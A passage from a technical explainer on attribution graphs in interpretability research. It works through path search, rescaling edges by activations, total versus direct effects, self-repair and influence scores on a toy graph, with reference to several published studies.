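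2. For each transcoder feature kept, take its encoder vector and multiply it by the weight of the connection to the target. An earlier node's contribution to this new vector is its contribution to the original target along the path. Attention heads get a similar vector that includes the attention weight.
3. Extend every path backwards in this way, keep the N best of the extended paths, and repeat for a chosen number of steps.

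A second algorithm merges the paths into a graph. It sums each node's contributions over all the distinct paths that begin there, and it tracks which path segments it has already counted to avoid counting any twice. The calculation follows the path-product rule, since the vector accumulates the weights and the earliest node's activation multiplies them once. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the result equals "input-times-gradient", an older attribution method that multiplies an input by the gradient of the output.

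The search needs only a small part of the graph, and it returns separate paths that a person can read one by one. It can also lose paths that matter. The printed algorithm ranks contributions by signed value, so negative ones are the first to go. Applied to the toy graph with N = 2, it starts from y and keeps both b (+8) and a (+3). At the next step it has three paths to choose from:

| Path | Contribution to y |
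|---|---|
| e→b→y | +20 |
| e→a→y | +3 |
| a→b→y | −12 |

It keeps the first two and drops the path through which a suppresses y. In the merged graph, a then contributes +3 to y, although its total effect is −9. Ranking by absolute size would fix this case, but any cut-off can still miss a large effect made up of many small paths, all of which a matrix inverse includes.

The algorithm still appears in recent work, though its role isn't always clear. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for individual reasoning steps written by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained a classifier to recognise incorrect steps from graph statistics, such as the number of active features and how densely they connect. On arithmetic problems, the classifier had an AUROC of 92.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is a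 perfect ranking, while the best alternative had 76.5. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the lead was smaller, at 70.2 to 62.6.

Zhao and colleagues write that they applied Dunefsky and colleagues' greedy path search, but they say in a footnote that they computed the graphs with Hanna and colleagues' library. That library selects nodes rather than paths, so if the footnote is accurate, they didn't use the path search. Ameisen and colleagues use a similar node-by-node procedure for long prompts and count the nodes they haven't yet explored as errors.

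### The unit error in raw edges

Attribution graphs usually display edge weights, but the product of those weights along a path is not generally the path's effect. In a→b→y, the edge from b to y has weight 8, which is the effect of all 4 units of b's activation, or 2 per unit. Feature a lowers b's activation by 6 units, so its effect on y through b is −6 × 2 = −12. Multiplying the edge weights gives −6 × 8 = −48, four times the correct value, because it counts the effect of b's whole activation for each unit.

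Every intermediate feature adds a factor of this kind. Since each edge weight is a source activation times a virtual weight, the product of the edges along a path equals

(correct path effect) × a_m₁ × a_m₂ × … × a_m_k

The path e→a→b→y has two intermediate features, each with an activation of 4, so its raw product is −192, 16 times the correct value of −12. Because the size of the error varies between paths, summing raw products can give a total with the wrong sign. The raw products for e's three paths to y are 12, 80 and −192, which sum to −100, but e's total effect is +11. For a, the raw total is 3 − 48 = −45, but the correct total is −9.

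The raw product also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If a transcoder represents b with twice the activation and a decoder vector half as long, it writes the same thing into the model, and the correct path effect is still −12. But the edge from a to b doubles to −12 while the edge from b to y stays at 8, so the raw product doubles to −96.

*SCAN* illustrates how easily this happens. Liu and colleagues define each entry of their matrix as a gradient times the source's activation, which makes it an edge weight. They justify multiplying the entries by citing the chain rule, but the chain rule applies to the gradients alone. If their code follows the printed definition, the method gives too much weight to paths through very active features when it selects which parts of the graph to keep. After 1,000 successive edits to Gemma2-2B on a benchmark of counterfactual statements, the method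 had made every requested change and left unrelated facts unchanged in 92% of cases. These results don't show whether any such overweighting did harm, because the method also retrains the decoder vectors of the features it selects, and that training could make up for an imperfect selection.

### Repairing the edges with a change of scale

Dividing each edge by its source's activation recovers the virtual weight, and W can then go into the inverse as before. Dividing each edge by its target's preactivation also works, and it has a simple interpretation: each edge becomes a signed share of the target's value. Write N for the matrix of these shares. Then

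N[t,s] = A(s→t) / h_t = w(s→t) · a_s / a_t

The second equality uses the fact that an active feature's activation equals its preactivation. Along a path, each intermediate activation now appears once on top, where the feature is a source, and once underneath, where it is a target. They cancel, and the product is the correct path effect divided by the value of the final target. For a→b→y,

(−6 / 4) × (8 / 11) = −12 / 11

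Multiplying by y's score of 11 gives −12. Adding the direct share of 3/11 gives a total of −9/11, or −9 after multiplying.

In matrix form, let D be the diagonal matrix with the activations on its diagonal, 1 for tokens and error nodes, and the scores for outputs. Then N = D⁻¹WD. Multiplying N by itself puts a D next to a D⁻¹, which cancel, so Nᵏ = D⁻¹WᵏD for every k. The entire series therefore changes scale in the same way:

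(I − N)⁻¹ − I = D⁻¹ [(I − W)⁻¹ − I] D

An output score can be zero or negative, and a score of zero would make the division impossible. But an output is never in the middle of a path, so its incoming edges don't need to be divided. The result is then the total effect itself, as in (−6 / 4) × 8 = −12.

The divisor must be the full preactivation, including biases. A graph file always contains the target's incoming edges, but their sum equals the preactivation only when the target has no biases. With the encoder bias of −1 from the previous section, b's activation is 3 and its edge to y is 6, but its incoming edges still sum to 4. Dividing by 3 gives the correct effect of a on y through b, (−6 / 3) × 6 = −12, while dividing by 4 incorrectly gives −9. The total effect of a over all paths is −9 with or without the bias. With the bias, ablating a raises y from 9 to 18.

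Missing edges cause the same error as biases. If pruning has removed some of b's incoming edges, or the sum leaves out the error nodes, the remaining edges no longer add up to b's preactivation.

### Older versions of the same sum

The geneticist Sewall Wright used the same method of multiplying along paths and then adding in path analysis, which he developed around 1920, partly to separate the effects of heredity and environment on the coats of guinea pigs. He drew causes and effects as a diagram of arrows and computed the correlation between two variables by multiplying the coefficients along each path that connects them and summing the products. He standardised each coefficient by multiplying the effect of one variable on the next by the standard deviation of the source and dividing by that of the target. This is the same change of scale as D⁻¹WD, with standard deviations in place of activations,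 and the standard deviations of intermediate variables cancel along a path just as the activations do.

Structural equation models, which social scientists adopted in the following decades, put Wright's diagrams into matrix form. If the matrix B holds the direct effects, the textbook formulas are (I − B)⁻¹ − I for total effects and (I − B)⁻¹ − I − B for indirect effects. "Direct", "indirect" and "total effect" mean the same as in a linear attribution graph. Some of these models contain feedback loops, as when price affects demand and demand affects price. A model with loops has infinitely many paths, and the sum over them converges only if every eigenvalue of B is smaller than 1 in magnitude. A condition on the size of the matrix, like the one in *SCAN*, therefore matters for models with loops.

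Social networks also contain many loops. In 1953 the statistician Leo Katz proposed measuring a person's status by counting all the chains of people who lead to them, multiplying a chain's weight by a factor α for each link. The sum is (I − αA)⁻¹ − I, where A records who chooses whom. The series converges only if α is small enough to outweigh the growth in the number of chains.

The discount has a second purpose, which is to make distant links count for less. Díaz (2009), in *Indirect Influences*, takes it as a starting principle that longer chains exert less influence, and compares four methods that turn a matrix D of direct influences into indirect ones:

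- MICMAC, a method from strategic planning, uses a single power of the matrix, such as D⁴ or D⁵, and so counts only paths of that length.
- PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine, adds a small link between every pair of nodes and takes the limit of ever higher powers. It requires non-negative entries.
- The heat kernel method includes paths of all lengths, and gives each node an influence on itself.
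- Díaz's own method, PWP, weights paths of length k by λᵏ/k!, where λ is a parameter that the user chooses, and it accepts negative entries.

None of these gives the total effect in the toy graph. MICMAC with the fourth power gives zero for every pair of nodes, since no path has four edges. When PWP is applied to W and the result is multiplied by a's activation, the influence of a on y is about −1.7 for λ = 1 and about +1.3 for λ = 0.25. The sign changes because a smaller λ gives the direct edge more weight relative to the path through b. Choosing a discount is reasonable when the entries are rough judgements about how things influence one another. In the toy graph, the entries are exact rates of change, and ablation gives a total effect of −9, which only the undiscounted sum reproduces.

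## When direct and total effects disagree

A feature's direct edge to a node approximates its total effect on that node only when its indirect effect is small. In the toy graph, a has a direct edge of +3 to y but a total effect of −9.

### Effects that pass through other features

In the acronym study described earlier, the model produces the answer "DAG" mostly through chains of features. Ameisen and colleagues group features that play the same role on the prompt. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but on this prompt they matter only because the word starts with D. The graph has a route to the answer from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The "Analytics" route runs through groups labelled "say _A" (an A in the second position), "say DA_" and "say DAG". Each group also has a direct edge to the score, carried by attention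 heads.

Ameisen and colleagues got results consistent with this when they suppressed parts of the chain in the original model. Suppressing the features for a word reduced the activity of the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activity of the "say DA_" features, as expected if both initials contribute to them.

The researchers also used the graph to predict the layers where "Analytics" should matter. They suppressed each "Analytics" feature from layer 1 up to an end layer, fixed the MLP outputs in that range at precomputed values, and let the later layers respond. They repeated this with different end layers. Because the intermediate groups sit at layer 13 and later, they expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13. They expected it to shrink as the end layer approached the last one, because intermediate features inside the fixed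 range can't pass the change on. When the range covers every layer, only the direct edges contribute, so the gap between the plateau and the final value roughly measures the indirect effect.

An intervention can miss a link in such a chain if it is too weak. Suppressing "say _A" at a strength of −1, which sets a feature to the negative of its original activation, had only a minor effect on "DAG", but suppressing it at −5 had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak result at −1 to the "say _A" group having only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and to "say _A" acting on the answer through the "say DA_" group.

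Ablating a feature changes it by its full activation. Setting it to −1 times its original activation changes it by twice that amount, and setting it to −5 times changes it by six times. If the response were linear, −5 would have three times the effect of −1, so the clear effect at −5 doesn't require a new mechanism. The effect could also come from later features crossing their thresholds, and two strengths are too few to tell these explanations apart.

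### Opposing paths

Feature a's direct and total effects have opposite signs because its path through b contributes −12, which outweighs the direct edge of +3. If each unit of b added 0.5 to y instead of 2, the path through b would contribute 4 × (−1.5) × 0.5 = −3. This would cancel the direct edge, so a's total effect would be zero. The score y would be 3 + 2 = 5, and ablating a would raise b to 10 but leave y at 5.

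A total effect of zero means that ablating a leaves this output unchanged on this prompt. But it still raises b from 4 to 10, so any other output that depends on b would change.

Cancellation of this kind also occurs in trained networks. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) studied a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. One neuron in the first hidden layer was strongly active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. The neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to that score. On images of a 3, their positive and negative contributions almost cancelled, although each was about as large as in cases where the same neuron strongly raised the score for 9 or lowered the score for 8.

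Their method works on neurons and averages the rates of change over a series of inputs between a blank baseline and the real image, so it differs from the path sum of an attribution graph. But if a network is linear over that range, both methods give the same path contributions, and the cancellation hides a unit in the same way.

### Parallel paths that add up

When a feature's indirect paths have the same sign as its direct edge, its total effect is larger than the direct edge alone. If the edge from a to b were +6 instead of −6, b would be 16 and y would be 35. The direct edge from a to y would still be +3, but the path through b would add 12, for a total of +15. Ablating a would lower y to 20. In a large graph, the extra effect can be spread over many small paths. A feature with a direct edge of +0.2 and thirty other paths worth +0.2 each has a total effect of +6.2, but a reader who follows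 the strongest edges would probably miss it.

In the Michael Jordan example, the name reaches the answer by two routes. The Michael Jordan features have direct edges to the "basketball" score, and they also raise features about basketball, which have positive edges to the same score. A separate route starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the Michael Jordan group and the "sport" group in turn, the "basketball" score changed a lot each time and the other group changed much less, as expected if the routes are separate. Suppressing the basketball features between Michael Jordan and the answer also had a large effect.

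### Where the linear total stops being exact

The total effect of −9 means that y changes by −2.25 for each unit of a, so doubling a from 4 to 8 should lower y from 11 to 2. But b's preactivation would then be 10 − 12 = −2, which is below its threshold, so b switches off and only the direct edge is left. As a result, y falls only to 0.75 × 8 = 6.

The table gives the linear prediction and the actual score for several values of a, with e held at 1:

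| Activation of a | b | Linear prediction for y | Actual y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 16 | 29 | 29 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 (original) | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 16 | 0 | −16 | 12 |

The prediction is exact until a reaches about 6.67, where b switches off. Beyond that, raising a increases y, because the path that made a's total effect negative is gone. At a = 16, y is higher than its original value. Ablating a also raises y, so a researcher who only amplified a strongly would conclude that it supports y, while one who only ablated it would conclude that it suppresses y.

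The matrix from the previous section also shows how far a source can move before the prediction fails. If M(t,s) is the change in feature t per unit of source s, t reaches its threshold θ_t when s has changed by

δ = (θ_t − h_t) / M(t,s)

For b, this is (0 − 4) / (−1.5), or about +2.67, which takes a from 4 to 6.67. The safe range ends at the first crossing in either direction, so a full check needs δ for every feature after s. It also needs the preactivations of features that are inactive on the prompt, because a change can activate them. The default graph leaves these features out.

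Inside the local replacement model, the matrix inverse is therefore exact under different conditions for different changes:

- For an infinitesimal change, it is exact unless some feature sits precisely at its threshold.
- For an ablation, it is exact if the same later features are active before and after.
- For a large steering change, the condition is the same as for ablation, but it is usually harder to meet because the source moves further.

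The size of an intervention doesn't by itself determine whether the linear formula holds. Steering a to −20, a strength of −5, gives y = 65, exactly as the formula predicts, because b only rises. But an ablation can make the formula fail. Suppose the edges into b were −2 from e and +6 from a. Feature b would still be 4 and y would still be 11, and a's total effect would be 3 + 12 = +15. By the formula, ablating a would lower y to −4. But b's preactivation would fall to −2, so b's activation would drop only from 4 to 0, and y would be 0.

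JumpReLU features make the break sharper. If b had a threshold of 1, its activation would drop from 1 to 0 as a passed 6, and y would drop from 6.5 to 4.5. The rate of change at a = 4 does not reveal this jump.

### Attention patterns and normalisation

Total effects computed by summing paths through the graph leave out whatever the direct effects leave out. Hanna and Ameisen note that the edges don't include a feature's effect on attention patterns. Summing more paths therefore won't recover that effect.

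Such an omission can be as large as the effect under study. Suppose an attention head in the earlier example puts a weight of 0.8 on the name "Sally", which adds 8 to the score of "Sally". The features for the first "Aunt" may be the reason the head attends there. If removing them cut the weight to 0.2, the head's contribution would fall to 2, a loss of 6. The path sum includes none of this loss because it holds the weight at 0.8. Attention weights also sum to 1 across positions, so the lost 0.6 would move to other words, and the head would add whatever it copies from them.

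Freezing the normalisation denominators also leaves out part of the model's response to an ablation. When an ablation makes the residual stream smaller, the real model divides by a smaller number, so every remaining contribution grows. If a feature supplies 8 of a score of 11, the path sum after its removal is 3, but the real score would be about 3.3 if the denominator also fell by 10%. The error nodes stay fixed too, although in the original model the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct can change when the MLP's input changes.

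Researchers have begun to extend attribution graphs to attention. According to Neuronpedia, the OpenMOSS group adds interpretable attention units to the MLP transcoders and calls the resulting models Complete Replacement Models. Neuronpedia can now generate graphs of this kind.

### Self-repair

Ablating a component sometimes changes a language model's output less than the component's direct effect suggests, because later components partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it while ablating whole attention layers during factual recall. Removing one layer caused another to increase its effect. They concluded that ranking components by total effect doesn't fully reflect how the intact network computes, and they asked whether responsibility for an answer lies with the component that normally produces it or with those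 that would compensate if it were removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and to ordinary pretraining text. They ablated each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied from head to head. They attributed part of the repair to normalisation and part to a small number of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written.

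The best-known case comes from a task in which GPT-2 Small must finish sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to" with the name that appears only once. Some heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate them, backup heads that otherwise contribute little take over. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* why testing one component at a time misses the backups. The usual experiment replaces a component's activation with its value on an altered prompt. They prove that the result contains an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For the backup heads, this term is negative and hides their importance.

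The interaction term is zero when everything after the component is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant. The local replacement model meets this condition as long as no feature crosses a threshold, so a single matrix can describe all its effects there. The interaction returns when a feature crosses a threshold. In the toy graph, raising a from 0 to 4 lowers y by 9 while e feeds 10 into b. If e stopped feeding b, b would be off at both values of a, and the same change in a would raise y by 3.

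In a real model the interactions can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on the name task, and the correct name's score advantage fell by 3.68. Ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Also ablating the other 118 heads therefore restored about 1 point, which could not happen if the heads' contributions were all positive and added up.

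Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account of what compensating components do. On their view, nothing switches on after an ablation. The later component was opposing the earlier one all along, and the ablation releases it. They tested this on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers moved their signal by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). They then measured the contribution E of each later component to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

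E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at the neutral point, and γ is a fixed coupling to the core. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Of 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The fitted lines predicted the response at intermediate doses to within a median of 9% of each component's range, whereas a component that switched on only after the signal disappeared would give a flat line and then a rise. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases checked.

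The cancelling version of the toy graph works in the same way. The edge of −6 from a to b is present before a is removed, and the total effect of zero already includes it, so y is 5 with or without a. A researcher who saw only the ablation might describe b as repairing the damage. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a path sum can capture some self-repair before any ablation, provided the compensation runs through features in the graph. The sum would miss compensation that works by changing attention patterns or activating previously inactive features.

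The evidence for this account is still narrow. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token position, and chose the later components because the words they promote or suppress relate to truth and falsity. The straight line holds only between the two natural values of the core's signal, and the response levels off beyond them. They also worked with neurons and directions in attention heads, so their results don't establish that transcoder features would capture the same couplings. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach on the name task followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

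### Choosing the quantity for the question

To find what feeds a node, a reader needs the direct effects on it, because these add up to its preactivation, apart from any biases. Total effects don't add up this way, since they can count the same path more than once.

The total effect is the right quantity for predicting what happens when a node is removed, because it accounts for the features that respond and has the correct sign when the direct edge doesn't. It is still a prediction about the local replacement model, so a careful reader would check whether any feature crosses its threshold and then ablate the node in the original model, letting attention change if the question is about the model's real behaviour. For strong steering, recomputing the replacement model's activations at the new value is safer than extrapolating linearly from the total effect.

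Neither signed effect, direct or total, is a reliable guide to which nodes are worth looking at. Ranking by direct effect would put the "Analytics" features too low. Ranking by total effect would discard a in the version where its paths cancel, although a takes 6 away from b and adds 3 to y. A useful ranking has to count strong paths whatever their sign, and influence does this by making the edges non-negative before adding up the paths.

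## Influence: absolute values and normalised edges

Influence measures how much a node matters to the output over all paths, regardless of the signs of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues use it to choose which parts of a graph to show, and Hanna and colleagues adopted the same algorithm for *circuit-tracer*. The calculation uses the same kind of matrix inverse as the total effect, but it first takes the absolute values of the edges and normalises them, so the two measures can rank the same nodes differently.

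### The procedure

Ameisen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They arrange the edge weights in a matrix with one row for each target and one column for each source.
2. They make every entry non-negative. Their description allows either taking absolute values or setting negative entries to 0, and their pseudocode takes absolute values.
3. They divide each row by its sum, so that every node's incoming edges add up to 1. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, and their rows stay at zero. The result is the matrix A. (With an arrow, as in A(s→t), the letter still stands for a single edge weight.)
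4. They add up all the paths, B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
5. They average the rows of B that belong to output nodes, weighting each row by the probability the model assigns to that token.

With absolute values, the toy graph's matrix A has these entries:

| Target | From e | From a | From b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 10/16 | 6/16 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 3/11 | 8/11 |

Feature b has one path to y, so its influence is 8/11. Feature a's direct edge contributes 3/11 and its path through b contributes 6/16 × 8/11 = 3/11, so its influence is 6/11. The token e has influence 1.

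Ameisen and colleagues call B the "indirect influence matrix", but B includes the direct edges, because the first term of its sum is A. Half of a's influence on y comes from the direct edge. Elsewhere in the same paper, "indirect" refers only to effects that pass through other features, and the right matrix for those would be B − A.

The scaling in step 3 removes the unit error of raw edges, because the shares into b stay at 10/16 and 6/16 regardless of the scale the transcoder uses for b's activation.

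In step 5, the weights have to multiply B from the left. The published pseudocode multiplies from the right, which would make the scores sum to zero, and it divides by that sum two lines later. The code that produced the paper's graphs therefore presumably used the correct order.

The choice of outputs affects the ranking. Suppose the toy graph had another candidate token z, with a single incoming edge from a, and that the model gave y a probability of 0.8 and z a probability of 0.2. Feature a's influence on z is 1, whatever the strength of the edge, because z has no other input. Its overall score becomes 0.8 × 6/11 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.64, while b's falls to 0.8 × 8/11, or about 0.58. Feature a now ranks above b, although the edges into y have not changed.

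### A random walk from the output

A node's influence is the chance that a random walk backwards through the graph visits it. The walk starts at an output, chosen according to the output probabilities. At each step it moves to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each with probability equal to its share. It ends at a node with no inputs.

In the toy graph, the walk can take three routes:

| Walk | Probability |
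|---|---|
| y, b, e | 8/11 × 10/16 = 5/11 |
| y, b, a, e | 8/11 × 6/16 = 3/11 |
| y, a, e | 3/11 |

Out of every 11 walks, an average of 8 pass through b, 6 pass through a and all 11 end at e.

The entry of Aᵏ for target y and source s is the chance that a walk starting at y is at s after k steps. Adding these chances over all k gives the expected number of visits to s. Because the graph has no cycles, a walk visits s at most once, so this sum is also the chance that the walk ever visits s. This process is an absorbing Markov chain.

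Every walk ends at exactly one token or error node, so the influences of all token and error nodes sum to 1 if the output weights do. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode uses the raw probabilities as weights, so if the graph's output nodes cover only 95% of the probability, the influences sum to 0.95. This constant factor does not affect the ranking. The replacement score is the share of walks that end at tokens rather than error nodes.

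The features' scores don't sum to 1, because a single walk can pass through several features. In the toy graph, the scores of a and b sum to 14/11. Adding e gives 25/11, or about 2.3, which is the average number of steps in a walk. For the same reason, a group's influence isn't the sum of its members' scores. To compute it, one would take the share of walks that visit at least one member. For a and b this share is 1, because every walk in the toy graph visits a or b.

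Researchers who map brains use the same arithmetic. Connectome Interpreter is software for analysing wiring diagrams of neurons, and its documentation page *Paths compression / “effective connectivity” calculation* starts from the fact that a neuron's upstream partners together make up 100% of its input. If A supplies 40% of B's input and B supplies 60% of C's, A's contribution to C along that path is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The page also compresses paths by matrix multiplication.

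The random walk backwards through the graph is a way to interpret the influence scores, not a process in the model. It also leaves out biases. Suppose a feature gets 9 from its encoder bias and 1 from its only active input. The input accounts for a tenth of the feature's activation of 10, but the walk always steps back to that input because its normalised edge weight is 1. With per-layer transcoders that have biases, influence can therefore assign a weak input the whole activation of a feature that would have been active without it.

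### The toy graph under three conventions

Besides taking absolute values, two other ways to handle negative edges are common. One is to set them to 0 before scaling, which gives a clamped version of influence. The other is to keep the signs and divide each edge by the target's preactivation. This gives the signed shares from the section on total effects, which aren't influence because they can be negative.

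For b, whose incoming edges are +10 and −6, the treatments give:

| Convention | Divisor | Share of e | Share of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 16 | 10/16 | 6/16 |
| Negatives set to 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Signed, divided by preactivation | 4 | 10/4 | −6/4 |

The shares sum to 1 in every row. The other nodes have only positive inputs, so their shares are the same under all three. The scores for y come out as follows, next to the change in y when a researcher ablates the node:

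| Node | Absolute | Negatives set to 0 | Signed shares | Change in y after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 | −11 |
| a | 6/11 | 3/11 | −9/11 | +9 |
| b | 8/11 | 8/11 | 8/11 | −8 |

Only the signed shares match the ablations. Multiplying them by y's score of 11 gives 11, −9 and 8, and ablating each node changes y by the negative of its value. Both unsigned conventions rank b above a, although ablating a raises y by 9 and ablating b lowers it by only 8.

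Feature e scores 1 under all three, so a sum of 1 over the starting nodes doesn't show that a tool used non-negative edges. If there are no biases, the sum is 1 whenever the incoming shares sum to 1, whether or not they are signed.

### Why b outranks a

The disagreement comes from the path from a through b. Its true effect on y is −12, and its signed share is −12/11. Under absolute influence its share is 3/11, a quarter of the signed share's magnitude, because b's inputs sum to 4 but their absolute values sum to 16.

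The same ratio appears on every path. Write G_t for the sum of the absolute values of t's incoming edges, and h_t for its preactivation. The influence along a path from s to t through features m₁ to m_k is then

|path effect| / G_t × (h_m₁ / G_m₁) × … × (h_m_k / G_m_k)

For a→b→y, this is 12/11 × 4/16 = 3/11. Each factor h/G is a feature's net input divided by the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. It equals 1 when all the inputs are positive, and it is small when large inputs nearly cancel. The factors multiply, so a path through three features like b would keep 1/64 of its size. Rankings by influence therefore favour paths through features whose inputs don't oppose each other over those through features whose inputs nearly cancel.

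Dividing by the preactivation without restoring the signs wouldn't fix the ranking. Feature a would then score 3/11 + 12/11 = 15/11, which overstates its effect because the two paths oppose each other. The absolute convention shrinks the path through b from 12 to 3 and adds it to the direct edge, where subtraction would be correct. The result, 6, is closer to 9 than either change alone would give, but only by coincidence.

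Keeping the signs while dividing by the sum of absolute values is worse. The path through b would contribute −6/16 × 8/11 = −3/11, which exactly cancels the direct edge, so a would score zero. The token e would score only 5/11. A program makes this mistake if it scales edges by the sum of their absolute values, restores the signs for display, and also uses the signed edges in the inverse.

The three conventions agree when there is no inhibition. If the edge from a to b were +6, b would be 16, its edge to y would be 32, and y would be 35. Feature a would score 3/35 + 6/16 × 32/35 = 15/35 under all three, and its total effect would be 15. In a graph with only positive edges and no biases, influence multiplied by the output score equals the total effect. In a real graph, the gap between the two depends on how much the active features inhibit each other.

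### What each convention is good for

Absolute values are useful for choosing which nodes to look at. In the cancelling version of the toy graph from the previous section, a's total effect is zero, but its influence is 3/5 + 6/16 × 2/5 = 0.75, well above b's 0.4, so a still ranks near the top.

Unsigned scores also allow pruning by percentage, which keeps the nodes that account for a chosen share of the total. This makes sense only if each additional node increases the running sum. The signed shares in the toy graph are 1, 8/11 and −9/11, which add up to 10/11, so the token e alone would account for 110% of the total. Ranking by the absolute values of the signed shares would put a and b in the right order here, but it would drop features whose paths cancel.

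Influence can also be computed when a graph file is missing some edges. Rescaling the remaining edges still gives shares that sum to 1 and scores between 0 and 1, although their values change. The signed calculation needs each target's full preactivation, which can't be computed from an incomplete list of edges.

Because it uses absolute values, influence doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Ablation shows that feature a lowers y, but a reader who saw only the influences, 6/11 for a and 8/11 for b, could easily conclude that both features support y. Hanna and colleagues describe the weight of a node in a feature circuit as the change in performance when the feature is set to 0, which is a total effect, but their library prunes by influence. The surviving nodes may therefore not be the ones with the largest total effects, as would happen in the toy graph if pruning kept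 only one of the two features.

Setting negative edges to 0 limits influence to what pushed the model towards the output. Every remaining path consists of supporting edges, so a score never mixes support with suppression. On the Michael Jordan prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" score and negative edges to the "football" score. If "football" is among the output nodes, taking absolute values counts the negative edges as influence and raises the basketball features' influence scores, whereas setting those edges to 0 ignores them.

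Clamping also loses information. In the toy graph, it assigns a score of 3/11 to a but doesn't show that a reduces b by 6. It also drops paths with two negative edges, even though these support the output. For example, a feature that suppressed a would raise b and therefore y, but clamping would remove both negative edges on that path.

Biases cause a further problem in clamped graphs. A feature with a large positive bias can be active even when all its incoming edges are negative. After clamping, its row is empty, so the walk stops there and the shares of the tokens and error nodes no longer sum to 1.

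Signed shares are the right choice for predicting an ablation, within the limits the previous section described. But they are hard to interpret as shares, because they can be negative or greater than 1, and they are less useful to a reader who only wants to know where to look in the graph.

### Does signed propagation become unstable?

The related method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) avoids negative values for stability, but it uses a different kind of graph. It traces how a prompt affects a long answer through the text the model writes along the way. The nodes are tokens or whole sentences. An edge runs from each token to every later generated token, and its weight comes from an existing attribution method, such as removing a token and measuring the change in the output.

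Their framework, CAGE, sets negative weights to 0 and scales each generated token's inputs to sum to 1. It then computes

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

This is the same matrix as B, because A(I − A)⁻¹ equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. To explain part of an answer, Walker and Ewetz add the rows for the tokens in that part and report the columns for the prompt. They also give a step-by-step version of the sum, but as written it multiplies the original edges only once, so it covers only paths of one and two steps. An implementation should use the matrix formula to include longer paths.

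Walker and Ewetz argue that passing negative values through the graph makes magnitudes unstable, causes signs to flip back and forth, and cancels information. They note that older explanation methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, also suppress negative signals at intermediate steps. They ran an ablation study to check that CAGE needs non-negative weights that sum to 1.

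In a graph over tokens, magnitudes can become unstable when signed scores nearly cancel before normalisation. Suppose a generated token has raw scores of +1.0 from one prompt token and −0.9 from another. Dividing by their sum, 0.1, gives shares of 10 and −9. If a later token depends half on this token and half on the first prompt token, the first prompt token's score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, and the second's becomes −4.5. These scores still sum to 1, but their size reflects only the near-cancellation in the earlier row. The later token's row does not correct for this, because an attribution method scores each generated token separately.

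In a transcoder graph, the later row does make up for it. Change the edge from a to b to −9.9. Then b's preactivation is 0.1, and its incoming shares are 100 and −99. But b's activation is also 0.1, so its edge to y is only 0.2, and y is 3.2. Feature a's signed share of y is

3/3.2 − 99 × 0.2/3.2 = −5.25

Multiplying this by 3.2 gives −16.8. Ablating a raises b to 10 and increases y by 16.8, to 20. The large share into b is offset by a small share out of it, because a feature's outgoing edges are proportional to its activation. The apparent instability correctly reflects that a holds b just above its threshold.

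The other objections apply only in part to transcoder graphs. Sign flips are real effects there, since a path with one negative edge lowers the output and a path with two raises it. Cancellation also occurs, and it is a good reason not to rank nodes by signed totals, but it does not make predictions of ablations less accurate. Unscaled propagation fails in transcoder graphs too, as the raw product of −192 for the path e→a→b→y showed, but dividing by activations fixes this without removing the signs.

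Signed shares do become fragile when the divisor is wrong. Suppose b had inputs of 10, −9.95 and 0.05, so that its preactivation is 0.1, and the graph file had lost the smallest edge, which is half a percent of the size of the largest. The remaining edges sum to 0.05, and using that sum as the divisor would double every remaining share into b. Walker and Ewetz's caution is therefore also justified for transcoder features when the graph is pruned and has no stored preactivations.

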